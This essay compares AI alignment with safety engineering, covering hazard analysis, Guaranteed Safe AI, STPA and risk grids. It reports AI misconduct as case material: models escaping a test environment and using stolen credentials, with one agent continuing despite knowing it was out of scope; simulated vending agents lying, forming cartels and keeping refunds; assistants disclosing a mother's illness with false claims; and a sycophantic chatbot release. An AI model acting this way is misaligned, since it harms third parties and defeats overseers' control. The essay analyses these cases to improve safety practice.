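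Khlaaf anticipates this reply. She says developers need risk assessments and additional oversight however good the intent, because complex systems at large scale fail in ways nobody has foreseen. Strictly speaking, this is a point about assurance. An AI with the right values might be harmless, but nobody would have good grounds to think so without looking for its hazards.

Developers also have to turn values into rules. They can't derive the braking limit or the safe gap in the lane-change example from "don't hurt other drivers" alone, because both also depend on facts about the world.

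Sometimes the facts that would show a task to be dangerous don't exist yet. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein interacts with its target. As far as anyone knows at the time, the work is harmless. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability can now be used to do harm. No improvement in the AI's values would have prevented this.

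Großmann argues against defining misalignment by bad outcomes. His example is an AI that invents the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2000. If transformers later caused severe harm, an outcome-based test would reclassify the AI as misaligned years after it did its work. "Aligned systems are safe" would then be true by definition, just as "systems that meet a complete specification are safe" was, and developers would have nothing to check before release.

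Großmann prefers to fix the target in advance and compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. An AI can meet such a target and still do harm.

Harm may also come from several AI systems working together. Großmann describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026) on models whose developer had trained them to follow a written set of principles. Groups of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. This is evidence that safety training may not carry over from one model to a group. It doesn't prove that perfectly aligned models can form a harmful group because, as Großmann acknowledges, the single models may not have been perfectly aligned.

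### Misalignment as a hazard

There is a stronger reply, and it uses Khlaaf's own definitions: an AI that pursues goals nobody gave it is in a hazardous condition.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. Fortune (2026) reports that the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and moved through OpenAI's network to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other security flaws to access internal data at Hugging Face, another AI platform. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which found that agents had recognised the attack was unintended. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that they should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

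Suppose a company's engineers carry out a hazard analysis before giving AI agents access to its network. They would surely list unauthorised use of systems by an agent as a hazard. To reduce the risk, they might restrict the network, issue credentials that soon expire, and monitor the agents. They might also train the agents to stop when a task would take them outside their instructions. Each of these measures leads to a safety requirement under Khlaaf's procedure. The training is alignment training, so in this case the hazard analysis does produce alignment as a safety requirement.

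"Be aligned" is too vague to serve as a requirement. A rule as specific as Khlaaf's lane rule might forbid the agents from using any credential that the company didn't issue to them, and limit how often they may violate this.

Some alignment research already aims at evidence of this kind. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws an analogy with safety-critical engineering and argues that alignment researchers must provide evidence that hazardous behaviours are absent, including those that hostile users or the system itself might cause. On this view, the 0.1% of test cases that a system fails are more informative than its score of 99.9%. Researchers who work to that standard do not confuse safety with intent in the way Khlaaf describes.

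Dung and Mai treat alignment techniques as layers of protection, each of which might fail. How much the layers reduce risk depends partly on whether they fail together. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of failure. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a chance of one in ten billion if their failures are independent and any one is enough to prevent harm. If the ten always fail together, the chance is still 10%.

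Real techniques fall somewhere in between. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Several might fail, for example, if AI capabilities jumped suddenly or if developers refused to accept the loss of performance that safety can require. The analysis is theoretical and includes no measured failure rates, so it can't show how large the overlap is. It does give developers a reason to add protection that doesn't depend on what the AI is trying to do, such as a network meant to contain the AI. That protection can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that had no direct internet access.

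### Guaranteed Safe AI

Another reply is that some AI researchers already write explicit specifications for safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the safety specification, or at least that the probability of the AI violating the specification is below some limit.

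These parts correspond closely to W, S ⊢ R. The world model is W, a description of the AI's behaviour takes the place of S, and the verifier establishes the entailment. The safety specification described by Dalrymple and colleagues usually concerns outcomes in the world, so Jackson would call it a requirement, R.

They rank ways of producing a safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

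| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules that an AI composes from parts, all of which humans have audited |
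| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties, which take substantial effort to write |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context |

A formal rule that a robot must not collide with anything is at Level 3, and engineers routinely write such rules. A written instruction that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, with another AI judging whether it has complied, is at Level 2. Formalising that instruction is hard because "harmful" is vague and the effects of advice depend on many facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues, citing Khlaaf, say that people can sometimes define harm for a particular context instead, as her lane rule does.

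Unlike the lower levels, a Level 7 specification would cover everything humans might want, including good restaurants and well-written letters, so it would encompass all of value alignment and not only the harms to avoid. An AI that provably met it would be both aligned and safe, to the extent that the world model was accurate. Levels 3 to 6 are more modest, because developers can specify particular harms without working out everything that people value.

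The paper's examples separate safety from function to varying degrees. A self-driving car has a full set of driving rules and a smaller core safety specification, which a backup system maintains when the car leaves the situations it was designed for. Khlaaf wants this kind of separation. For software that translates programs from one programming language to another, however, the specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain security flaws. For a medical AI, it requires accurate diagnosis and effective treatment. Equivalence and accuracy are mainly system requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues openly use "safety" for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, which is close to the usage Khlaaf objects to.

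Any guarantee also depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then an AI that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, the formula guarantees a probability of about 90% over 1,000 steps but only about 37% over 10,000. The true probability may be higher, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

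Großmann objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption in open and changing environments. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Jackson put every relevant fact about lifts in W for the same reason. This is a good defence of writing assumptions down, but an explicit assumption can still be false, as the one about turning wheels was in the reverse-thrust example.

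### Intent and harm in four cases

An AI system may or may not do what its developer or user intends, and it may or may not cause harm. All four combinations are possible:

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent matched** | An assistant books the restaurant that its user asked for | A model directs police to areas where it predicts crime, and the resulting records lead it to send more police to the same areas |
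| **Intent not matched** | A household robot brings home carrots instead of crackers | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |

The two harmless cases are adapted from Baum. The policing case comes from Ensign and colleagues (2018), whose work Großmann describes. Police observe more crime where there are more police, so a model that learns from their observations may keep sending officers to the same area in a feedback loop. This can happen even if the observed crime accurately reflects the underlying crime rate wherever the police go. The model sends officers where it predicts crime, as the police force wanted, but residents of those areas get far more policing than the crime rate justifies.

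The police force may never have intended the loop, but if "what people intended" includes every consequence, almost any accident counts as a failure to match intent, and only deliberate harm is left in the top right of the table. The classification is informative only if people record what they intend before they see what happens, as Großmann recommends. It also depends on which kind of alignment is meant. The robot with the carrots didn't match its user's intent, but it was intent-aligned in Christiano's sense if it was trying to bring the right thing.

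### How far alignment goes towards safety

The four cases show that matching intent is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding harm. They don't show how often each combination occurs, and matching intent could still prevent most harm. Suppose an AI agent does 1,000 jobs. It does what its user intended in 990 of them, and two of those cause harm. It does something else in the other ten, and five of those cause harm. Matching intent in all 1,000 jobs would reduce the harmful jobs from seven to about two, an improvement too large for a safety engineer to ignore. But tests of intent-matching would not find the remaining two, because in those jobs the agent did what its user intended.

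Khlaaf is therefore right that alignment does not establish safety, at least if alignment is defined so that developers can test for it before they see the consequences. She goes too far if she means that alignment is never part of safety, because a hazard analysis can make it a safety requirement. For the company with AI agents on its network, good evidence of alignment would support the claim that the agents are unlikely to seek access they weren't given. The company would need separate evidence about what happens when an authorised user asks for something harmful, or when an agent deletes the wrong records while trying to help.

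## How could treating intent-matching as safety mislead developers?

Khlaaf writes that confusing intent-matching with safety "has allowed those building AI systems to abdicate safety". This is a claim about behavior, and developers could confuse the two and still do everything a safety engineer would ask. The claim therefore needs an explanation of how the confusion leads to worse decisions. Khlaaf and others have suggested several explanations, some with much better evidence than others.

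### Testing stops when the behaviour looks right

If a team thinks an AI system is safe once tests show it behaves as they intended, they have no reason to ask who could get hurt when it works as planned. The best-documented case that looks like this is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes an exchange from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs. ChatGPT replied: "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

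OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. In training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to favor responses that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

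OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about malicious users, with no test for sycophancy |

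OpenAI chose the good scores over the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The release finished on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first public explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

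This case only partly fits Khlaaf's account. The update did not match OpenAI's intent, because the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. The update matched a substitute for that intent, the approval of the people who tried it. OpenAI also didn't treat good behaviour as the whole of safety, since it had separate safety tests. But it reviewed sycophancy as part of general behaviour, and that review was less formal and did not block releases. The problem was partly that OpenAI had not classed sycophancy as a safety issue.

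A hazard analysis might have moved that line. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. In terms of W, S ⊢ R, the facts in W had changed. An analyst who started from an ill or lonely person asking ChatGPT for advice would probably have listed excessive agreement as a hazard, however much users enjoyed it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials go well.

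### People outside the conversation

Tests of intent-matching can leave out everyone except the developer and the user. Khlaaf lists model subjects and data subjects, as well as users, among the people a risk assessment should consider. If an employer uses a model to score job applications, for example, the applicants are its subjects even if they never use it.

AI assistants can affect other people in ways their users may not notice. *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, describes a test in which six assistants were asked to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. The assistants could read the live web, but Vals AI intercepted their messages and simulated the replies. In 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, including 50 to a member of parliament's office and 18 to local councillors.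 Fable 5.1 told five organisations about a mother's illness, a private family matter, and falsely claimed that it explained the late request. Some users might welcome such persistence, but the mother and the politician's staff would have had no say in it.

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has looked at a starker case, in which the model's goal is to make money. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers by email, stocks the machine and deals with customers who want refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that its primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. That goal doesn't mention customers, suppliers or rivals. In another version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

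Some models treated all three groups badly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". It also fixed the price of water with one rival and raised its Kit Kat prices by 75% when another rival ran out of them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a newer model planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

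Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the fullest comparison. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. For example, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower prices.

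| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |

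A developer who checked only the balance would rank GPT-6 Sol second and see nothing wrong with it. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so the goal didn't require dishonesty, but it gave no reason to avoid lying either. A safety requirement such as "pay every refund you promise" would have given one.

Even a requirement like this involves deciding whose interests count. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. It broke its word to the rivals, but its customers got cheaper drinks.

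The tests also show how slippery "aligned" can be. Andon Labs gave its post on Opus 4.8 the subtitle "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", because that model stopped lying about refunds but made less money. By a literal reading of the instructions, it was the earlier models that did what they were told. (The lower earnings may have little to do with honesty. At a conference covered by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson, who presented the results, linked them to Anthropic's removal of a part of training meant to develop business skills.)

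Nobody lost real money in these games, and the models often knew they were in a simulation. Opus 4.8 joined one cartel partly because it reasoned that the simulation allowed it. More importantly for Khlaaf's argument, the results are evidence about models rather than developers, because Andon Labs chose a narrow goal to see what would happen. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Andon Labs later gave models real money to run 15 businesses, it set rules alongside the profit goal, including easy refunds and a ban on contacting strangers to sell things. All 15 businesses lost money, but there was no comparison group without the rules, so the losses don't show how much the rules cost.

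### A human in the loop

Companies often respond to worries about an AI system by saying that a human is in the loop. Khlaaf objects that this phrase can cover almost anything. She argues that developers have claimed a system is inherently value-aligned because people label its data or correct its answers in training, and have used this claim to overlook further safety measures. Pointing to these people can also shift accountability onto them.

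She adopts an existing list of nine roles a human might have. These include correcting the system, taking over when it fails, slowing it down, taking responsibility for its decisions, and being there as a "warm body". The roles need different conditions. Suppose a bank employee reviews AI-assisted loan decisions. If the job is to catch mistakes, the employee needs the applicant's details, enough time and the authority to overrule the system. Someone who reviews 480 applications in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, which is probably too little. If the job is only to make sure that applicants can talk to a person, one minute might be enough, but then the employee isn't protecting anyone from bad decisions. A regulator who hears that "a human reviews every loan" could easily assume that the employee is there to catch mistakes.

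Human involvement isn't evidence of safety by itself. For example, the thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update came from people, and they probably made the model more sycophantic.

Even a clearly defined role needs to be tested under realistic conditions. Boeing gave pilots the specific job of stopping MCAS, but tested them without the alarms they would face. To test its reviewers, a bank could, for example, slip some wrong decisions into their normal workload and count how many they catch.

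Khlaaf's reasoning is convincing, but she cites earlier work for the claim that developers use humans in this way. She doesn't count how many do, or show that any of them would otherwise have taken more precautions.

### Borrowed words

Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means trying to get harmful outputs from a model so that its developer can change the model. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would describe this better.

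The difference could matter to a customer. Suppose testers spend a week trying to make a bank's chatbot reveal other people's account details, and succeed five times in 1,000 attempts. The bank learns how often these attempts worked, but not how quickly its staff would notice a real attacker or whether they could then shut the chatbot down. A manager who knows the term from cybersecurity might think the exercise had tested the staff's response too.

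This seems to be the weakest of the mechanisms, though. Words often change meaning between fields, and a developer can avoid the problem by describing the test, since the label mostly misleads people who see nothing else. OpenAI describes its red teaming as testing robustness against known harms and looking for new risks, so nobody who read that would think it had tested how its staff respond to an attack.

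The meaning of "safety" has also changed. The psychologist Nick Haslam noticed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children, and now includes single acts and the behaviour of adults at work. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has similarly widened beyond its engineering meaning to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing.

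They don't argue that this is good or bad overall. They think it has helped people consider more of the ways AI can cause harm, and could encourage developers to specify which harms a safety case covers. But they also connect it with growing disputes between groups working on different parts of AI safety.

A broad term like "safety" can mislead when the speaker and listener take it to cover different things. OpenAI could have truthfully told the public that the GPT-4o update had passed the safety tests required for release, and someone with depression might have taken that to mean the model was safe for them to confide in. But the broad meaning also makes it natural to treat emotional over-reliance as a safety problem, as OpenAI did after withdrawing the update. Returning to the narrow meaning would make the word clearer, but it might make such harms easier to ignore.

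### "Aligned", on whose evidence?

Khlaaf mainly argues that an AI could be aligned and still be unsafe. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues separately that developers haven't shown their AIs to be aligned in the first place. When companies say that a model is aligned, he writes, they mean that "it seems that way to them". He calls the difficulty of finding out whether an AI is trustworthy the assurance problem. He thinks it could be much harder to solve than alignment itself, because developers shape a model through trial and error, a bit like training a dog with treats, and can't tell from the result what its goals are. A more capable AI might also behave well only because it had worked out what its testers wanted to see.

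Krueger partly blames the history of the word "alignment". In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls that people worried about extinction started using "AI alignment" for the problem of stopping a superintelligent AI from going rogue. GPT-3, a later language model, continued whatever text it was given instead of following instructions. Researchers needed to make such models useful, and many began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. Progress on this newer problem can therefore sound like progress on the original one.

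An essay published by Reboot made the related complaint that people in the field were really solving the problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

Krueger lists five confusions in how people use "alignment":

- They treat being aligned as if it were the same as having evidence of it.
- They call an AI aligned or not, when alignment is a matter of degree.
- They don't distinguish a tool that behaves as intended from an agent whose values are good enough for it to run things unsupervised.
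- They suggest that today's techniques will work on superintelligent AI.
- They assume that solving alignment would prevent every catastrophe, although an AI could be aligned with a company that cares only about profit.

Calling an agent "aligned" doesn't help an engineer much unless we also know how often it does what its user intended and what it will be used for. An agent that handles 10,000 payments a day and does what its user intended 99.9% of the time still gets ten payments wrong every day. Whether this is acceptable depends on how large the payments are and whether anyone can reverse them.

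Krueger is right that the five confusions he lists all make the situation look better than it is, but other confusions make it look worse. For example, he points out that an AI may fail to do what someone wants because it doesn't know how. Anyone who calls every such mistake "misalignment" will overstate how often AIs have the wrong goals. Krueger also gives no example of a company that released a model because it had confused alignment with assurance.

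The two criticisms need different remedies. To answer Krueger, a developer needs better evidence about what a model is trying to do. That evidence wouldn't answer Khlaaf, because the selling program in the Flash Crash would still have been dangerous even if its owner had proved that it sold at the chosen rate.

### Does the confusion change decisions?

Some developers clearly distinguish alignment from other parts of safety, at least in what they publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the alignment assessment separately from tests of the model's safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and safety as an agent. A later version (Anthropic, 2026) links to a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. OpenAI tests whether its most capable models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or create biological weapons, which would be dangerous even if a model did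 exactly what its user wanted. Developers also add protection outside the model, such as monitoring, which would make little sense if they thought alignment was enough.

Individual researchers can hold both ideas at once, too. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), for example, defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", which is close to intent-matching, but also argues that detection is more important than prevention.

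Separate chapters in a document count against the simple version of the charge, that developers think a system is safe because it does what they intend. They don't prove that the work behind them was adequate or that developers' safety cases meet an engineer's standard.

A competing explanation for cases where developers did too little is that they may understand the distinction and release a product anyway, because users like it or a competitor is about to release something similar. Staff at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the April update, but the company had no test for it and was unwilling to let testers' doubts outweigh good ratings. Better vocabulary might have helped a little with developing a test, but it's hard to see how it would have made the company more willing to act on the testers' doubts.

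The claim that the confusion changes decisions rests mostly on argument and a few cases. Researchers could test it more directly by giving similar teams the same AI system and asking half of them to show that it is aligned and the other half to show that it is safe. They would first plant hazards in the system, some that arise when it malfunctions and others that arise when it works as intended. If Khlaaf is right, the "aligned" teams should miss more of the hazards from intended behaviour than the "safe" teams, but find about as many malfunctions. If both groups miss the same hazards, the choice of word probably doesn't matter much. Even a clear difference might not hold at a company with a release date to meet.

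An investigator could use company records to check, for each harmful incident, whether the developer had listed the hazard before release, whether there was a test for it, and who decided to go ahead. If many incidents involved unlisted hazards, that would fit Khlaaf's explanation, especially if teams had stopped looking for hazards once the system behaved as intended. Finding many listed hazards that managers had accepted would point to commercial pressure or poor judgement instead. The GPT-4o update would fall in between, since staff had discussed the hazard but nobody had made it part of the release decision.

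## How does safety engineering derive and meet safety requirements?

Safety engineers usually start by stating where and how people will use a system. They then look for ways it could cause harm there, rate each hazard, and add safety requirements until the remaining risk is tolerable. Next, they gather evidence that the system meets those requirements, and they monitor it until its owner retires it. They keep a written record of every hazard they find, and someone has to decide what to do about each one before the system goes into use. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, covers a system from design to disposal.

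Khlaaf's paper briefly uses the example of a neural network that classifies images of skin as cancerous or not. She gives only one hazard record entry for the network, so the clinic that uses it below and the clinic's figures are hypothetical.

### Stating where people will use the system

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system should work properly. The term comes from automated driving. A car's makers might design it for motorways in clear weather, and evidence that it is safe there does little to show that it is safe on city streets in snow. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design of aircraft rather than "vehicles" in general. She wants developers of general-purpose AI models to do a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because there are too many possible uses to assess together.

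She proposes five categories for describing the domain of an AI system:

- **Application:** the field of use, such as health or finance.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including the people who label the data and the people the model makes judgements about.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the source code or the user interface.
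- **Protected characteristics:** race, age, disability and so on.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose or expose, including data, money and staff.

These categories are useful prompts, but they don't set limits as "motorways in clear weather" does. A doctor who sees "race" in a field still can't tell whether the classifier works on dark skin. The clinic would also need a statement such as "adults only, photographs from this model of camera, and skin tones within the range that the developers tested".

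### Looking for hazards

People asked to list hazards tend to think first of accidents they have heard about, so engineers use methods that help them find others. One method is to apply guide words to each step of a process. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early", "late" and several others. If the step is "the classifier sends its result to the doctor", then "no" suggests a lost result, "late" suggests one that arrives after the appointment, and "other than" suggests another patient's result.

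In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers examine how each part of a system could fail. This suits parts that break, but a system can also be dangerous when nothing has broken, as the Flash Crash showed. Leveson and her colleague John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases. Engineers use it to examine who or what controls each process and how their commands could be wrong for the situation.

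Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a system under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The analysis goes like this:

1. **Losses.** The analysts list the outcomes that stakeholders want to avoid. Here these are death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to a doctor's credibility, and loss of patients' privacy.
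2. **Hazards.** They list the conditions that could lead to those losses, such as a model that is not accurate enough or one whose output doctors can't interpret.
3. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. A doctor orders tests, and the warning system gives the doctor information. If the hospital obliges doctors to act on every warning, however, the system controls the doctor.
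4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if someone fails to give it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it going for too long or too short a time. A doctor might order a blood test too late, for example, or stop a course of antibiotics too early.
5. **Loss scenarios.** They work out why each unsafe action might happen. The doctor might not understand the warning. Or the developers might have trained the model on measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, in which case it may only warn doctors about babies they were already worried about.

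Each scenario suggests a safety requirement. The last one, for example, suggests requiring the developers to exclude any measurement that doctors take only once they suspect sepsis.

### Trials of STPA on AI

Besides the sepsis system, Rismani and colleagues studied an insulin pump whose dose an AI system adjusts for each patient, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The steps of STPA needed little change. The main difference was in the losses, which for the image generators included loss of creativity and diversity as well as loss of quality and reputation.

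The unsafe control actions were of three main types. Some were malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin. Others were bad design decisions or misuse, such as a filter for harmful images with the wrong threshold. The rest were failures of communication between teams, often because the people who trained a model had no contact with the people who collected its data. An analysis of the model alone would probably miss that cause. The researchers turned what they learned into PHASE, a guide for people without training in safety engineering.

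The study shows that people can use STPA on AI systems and that it turns up plausible hazards, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods, because the researchers didn't compare it with any. The lead author did the analyses, colleagues and outside experts checked them, and only four people tried an early draft of the guide. The researchers acknowledge that STPA takes time and expertise, and that a diagram of commands and feedback poorly describes people who make decisions together.

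In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a more advanced system, an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. One unsafe action would be for staff to delay shutting the agent down after it tried to send confidential code outside the company. Mylius found mostly organisational causes for such a delay. Managers might want to finish an urgent project first, and the security staff might lack the authority to overrule them.

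Mylius found factors that other researchers had not made explicit in their earlier sketch of a safety case for the same scenario. This is a weak test of the method, since they hadn't meant the sketch to be complete. The scenario was also hypothetical, and Mylius worked through only four unsafe actions in detail. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and he recommends piloting the method on a real system and tracking both the cost and the hazards found.

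Google's trial of STPA on the reliability of its services gives some evidence of how much work the method takes. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the claim about prevented incidents was made in hindsight, and the systems weren't frontier AI.

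Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The participants' first reactions to STPA and FMEA, which the interviewer had just introduced, suggested that the methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.

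### Recording and rating a hazard

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is to cause harm, so engineers have to do that separately. Khlaaf's entry for the skin-cancer classifier shows what they write down:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design: model training |
| Hazard | The dataset does not properly identify or represent some groups of people |
| Trigger event | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
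| Application | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Assets | Data |
| Potential effects | A higher risk that the classifier misses a cancer or calls it benign |
| Risk index | 2B |

Two more columns, for recommended mitigations and the risk index after mitigation, are blank. Khlaaf's other examples of hazards vary widely. In one, a self-driving car calculates an invalid value for the speed limit and accelerates out of control. In another, a person who labels training data is distressed by reading hateful material about their own gender identity.

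The code 2B comes from a grid in MIL-STD-882E. The number gives the severity of the harm and the letter gives its frequency. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, show the level of risk in each cell:

| Frequency | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
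| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

So 2B is a high risk. In Khlaaf's version of the categories, "critical" includes consequential errors that affect many people, while "catastrophic" includes death. A missed skin cancer can kill, so I think 1B would be at least as reasonable. The risk is high either way, but if the developers later reduced the hazard's probability to "remote", a severity of 2 would leave a medium risk and a severity of 1 a serious one.

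Khlaaf describes the index as based on the product of probability and severity, but these codes are rankings, so multiplying them isn't meaningful. If we score severity from 4 (catastrophic) to 1 (negligible) and frequency from 5 (frequent) to 1 (improbable), then 2E (3 × 1) and 4C (1 × 3) both come to 3, yet the grid rates 2E as medium and 4C as low. FMEA has a similar problem because it multiplies scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection. A rare but deadly failure can get the same product as a trivial one that happens constantly.

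The frequency bands are also very uneven. A second set of NDIA slides gives "remote" as between one in a million and one in a thousand, so one 2D hazard could be nearly a thousand times as likely as another. According to the slides, a committee chose the numbers, and one in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed unattainable. The slides also say that the numbers in an earlier edition of the standard apply to each item, not to a whole fleet. This matters for widely used software. A harm with a one-in-two-million chance per patient is "improbable", but an app that screened 20 million people would cause about ten cases.

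Khlaaf doesn't derive the B in her 2B rating. She leaves the estimation of likelihood outside her paper's scope and says it will need new techniques from fields ranging from machine learning to social science. The 2B therefore illustrates how to fill in a record and is not a finding about any real classifier. A clinic that copied it would be guessing at the likelihood, which is the most important column in the table.

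### How much risk is tolerable?

The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition assigns the decision to that authority but provides no guidance on how to make it.

Bloomfield and Rushby, like Habli, treat the decision as a social one, and the answer varies by technology. People tolerate road deaths more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains, and they may be stricter still about machines. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that being killed by a self-driving car is 100 times less tolerable than being killed in an accident caused by a human driver.

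A system can lower the average risk while raising it for some people. Suppose the clinic's doctors miss 10% of skin cancers, while the classifier misses 5% of cancers on light skin and 25% on dark skin. If a tenth of the cancers are in patients with dark skin, the classifier misses 7% overall, which is better than the doctors. But patients with dark skin would be much worse off, and it would be odd to call that tolerable because everyone else gained.

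British safety law also requires companies to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* explains that a company can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A measure that costs £50,000 and prevents £40,000 worth of harm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP the company would almost certainly have to adopt it. The principle keeps companies under pressure to improve systems that are already fairly safe, though people still have to judge what counts as "grossly" disproportionate.

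All of this is harder with machine learning. Khlaaf points out that engineers struggle to set a tolerable level for a failure if they can't measure how often it happens, and that models can fail in ways nobody has seen before.

### From requirements to safety functions

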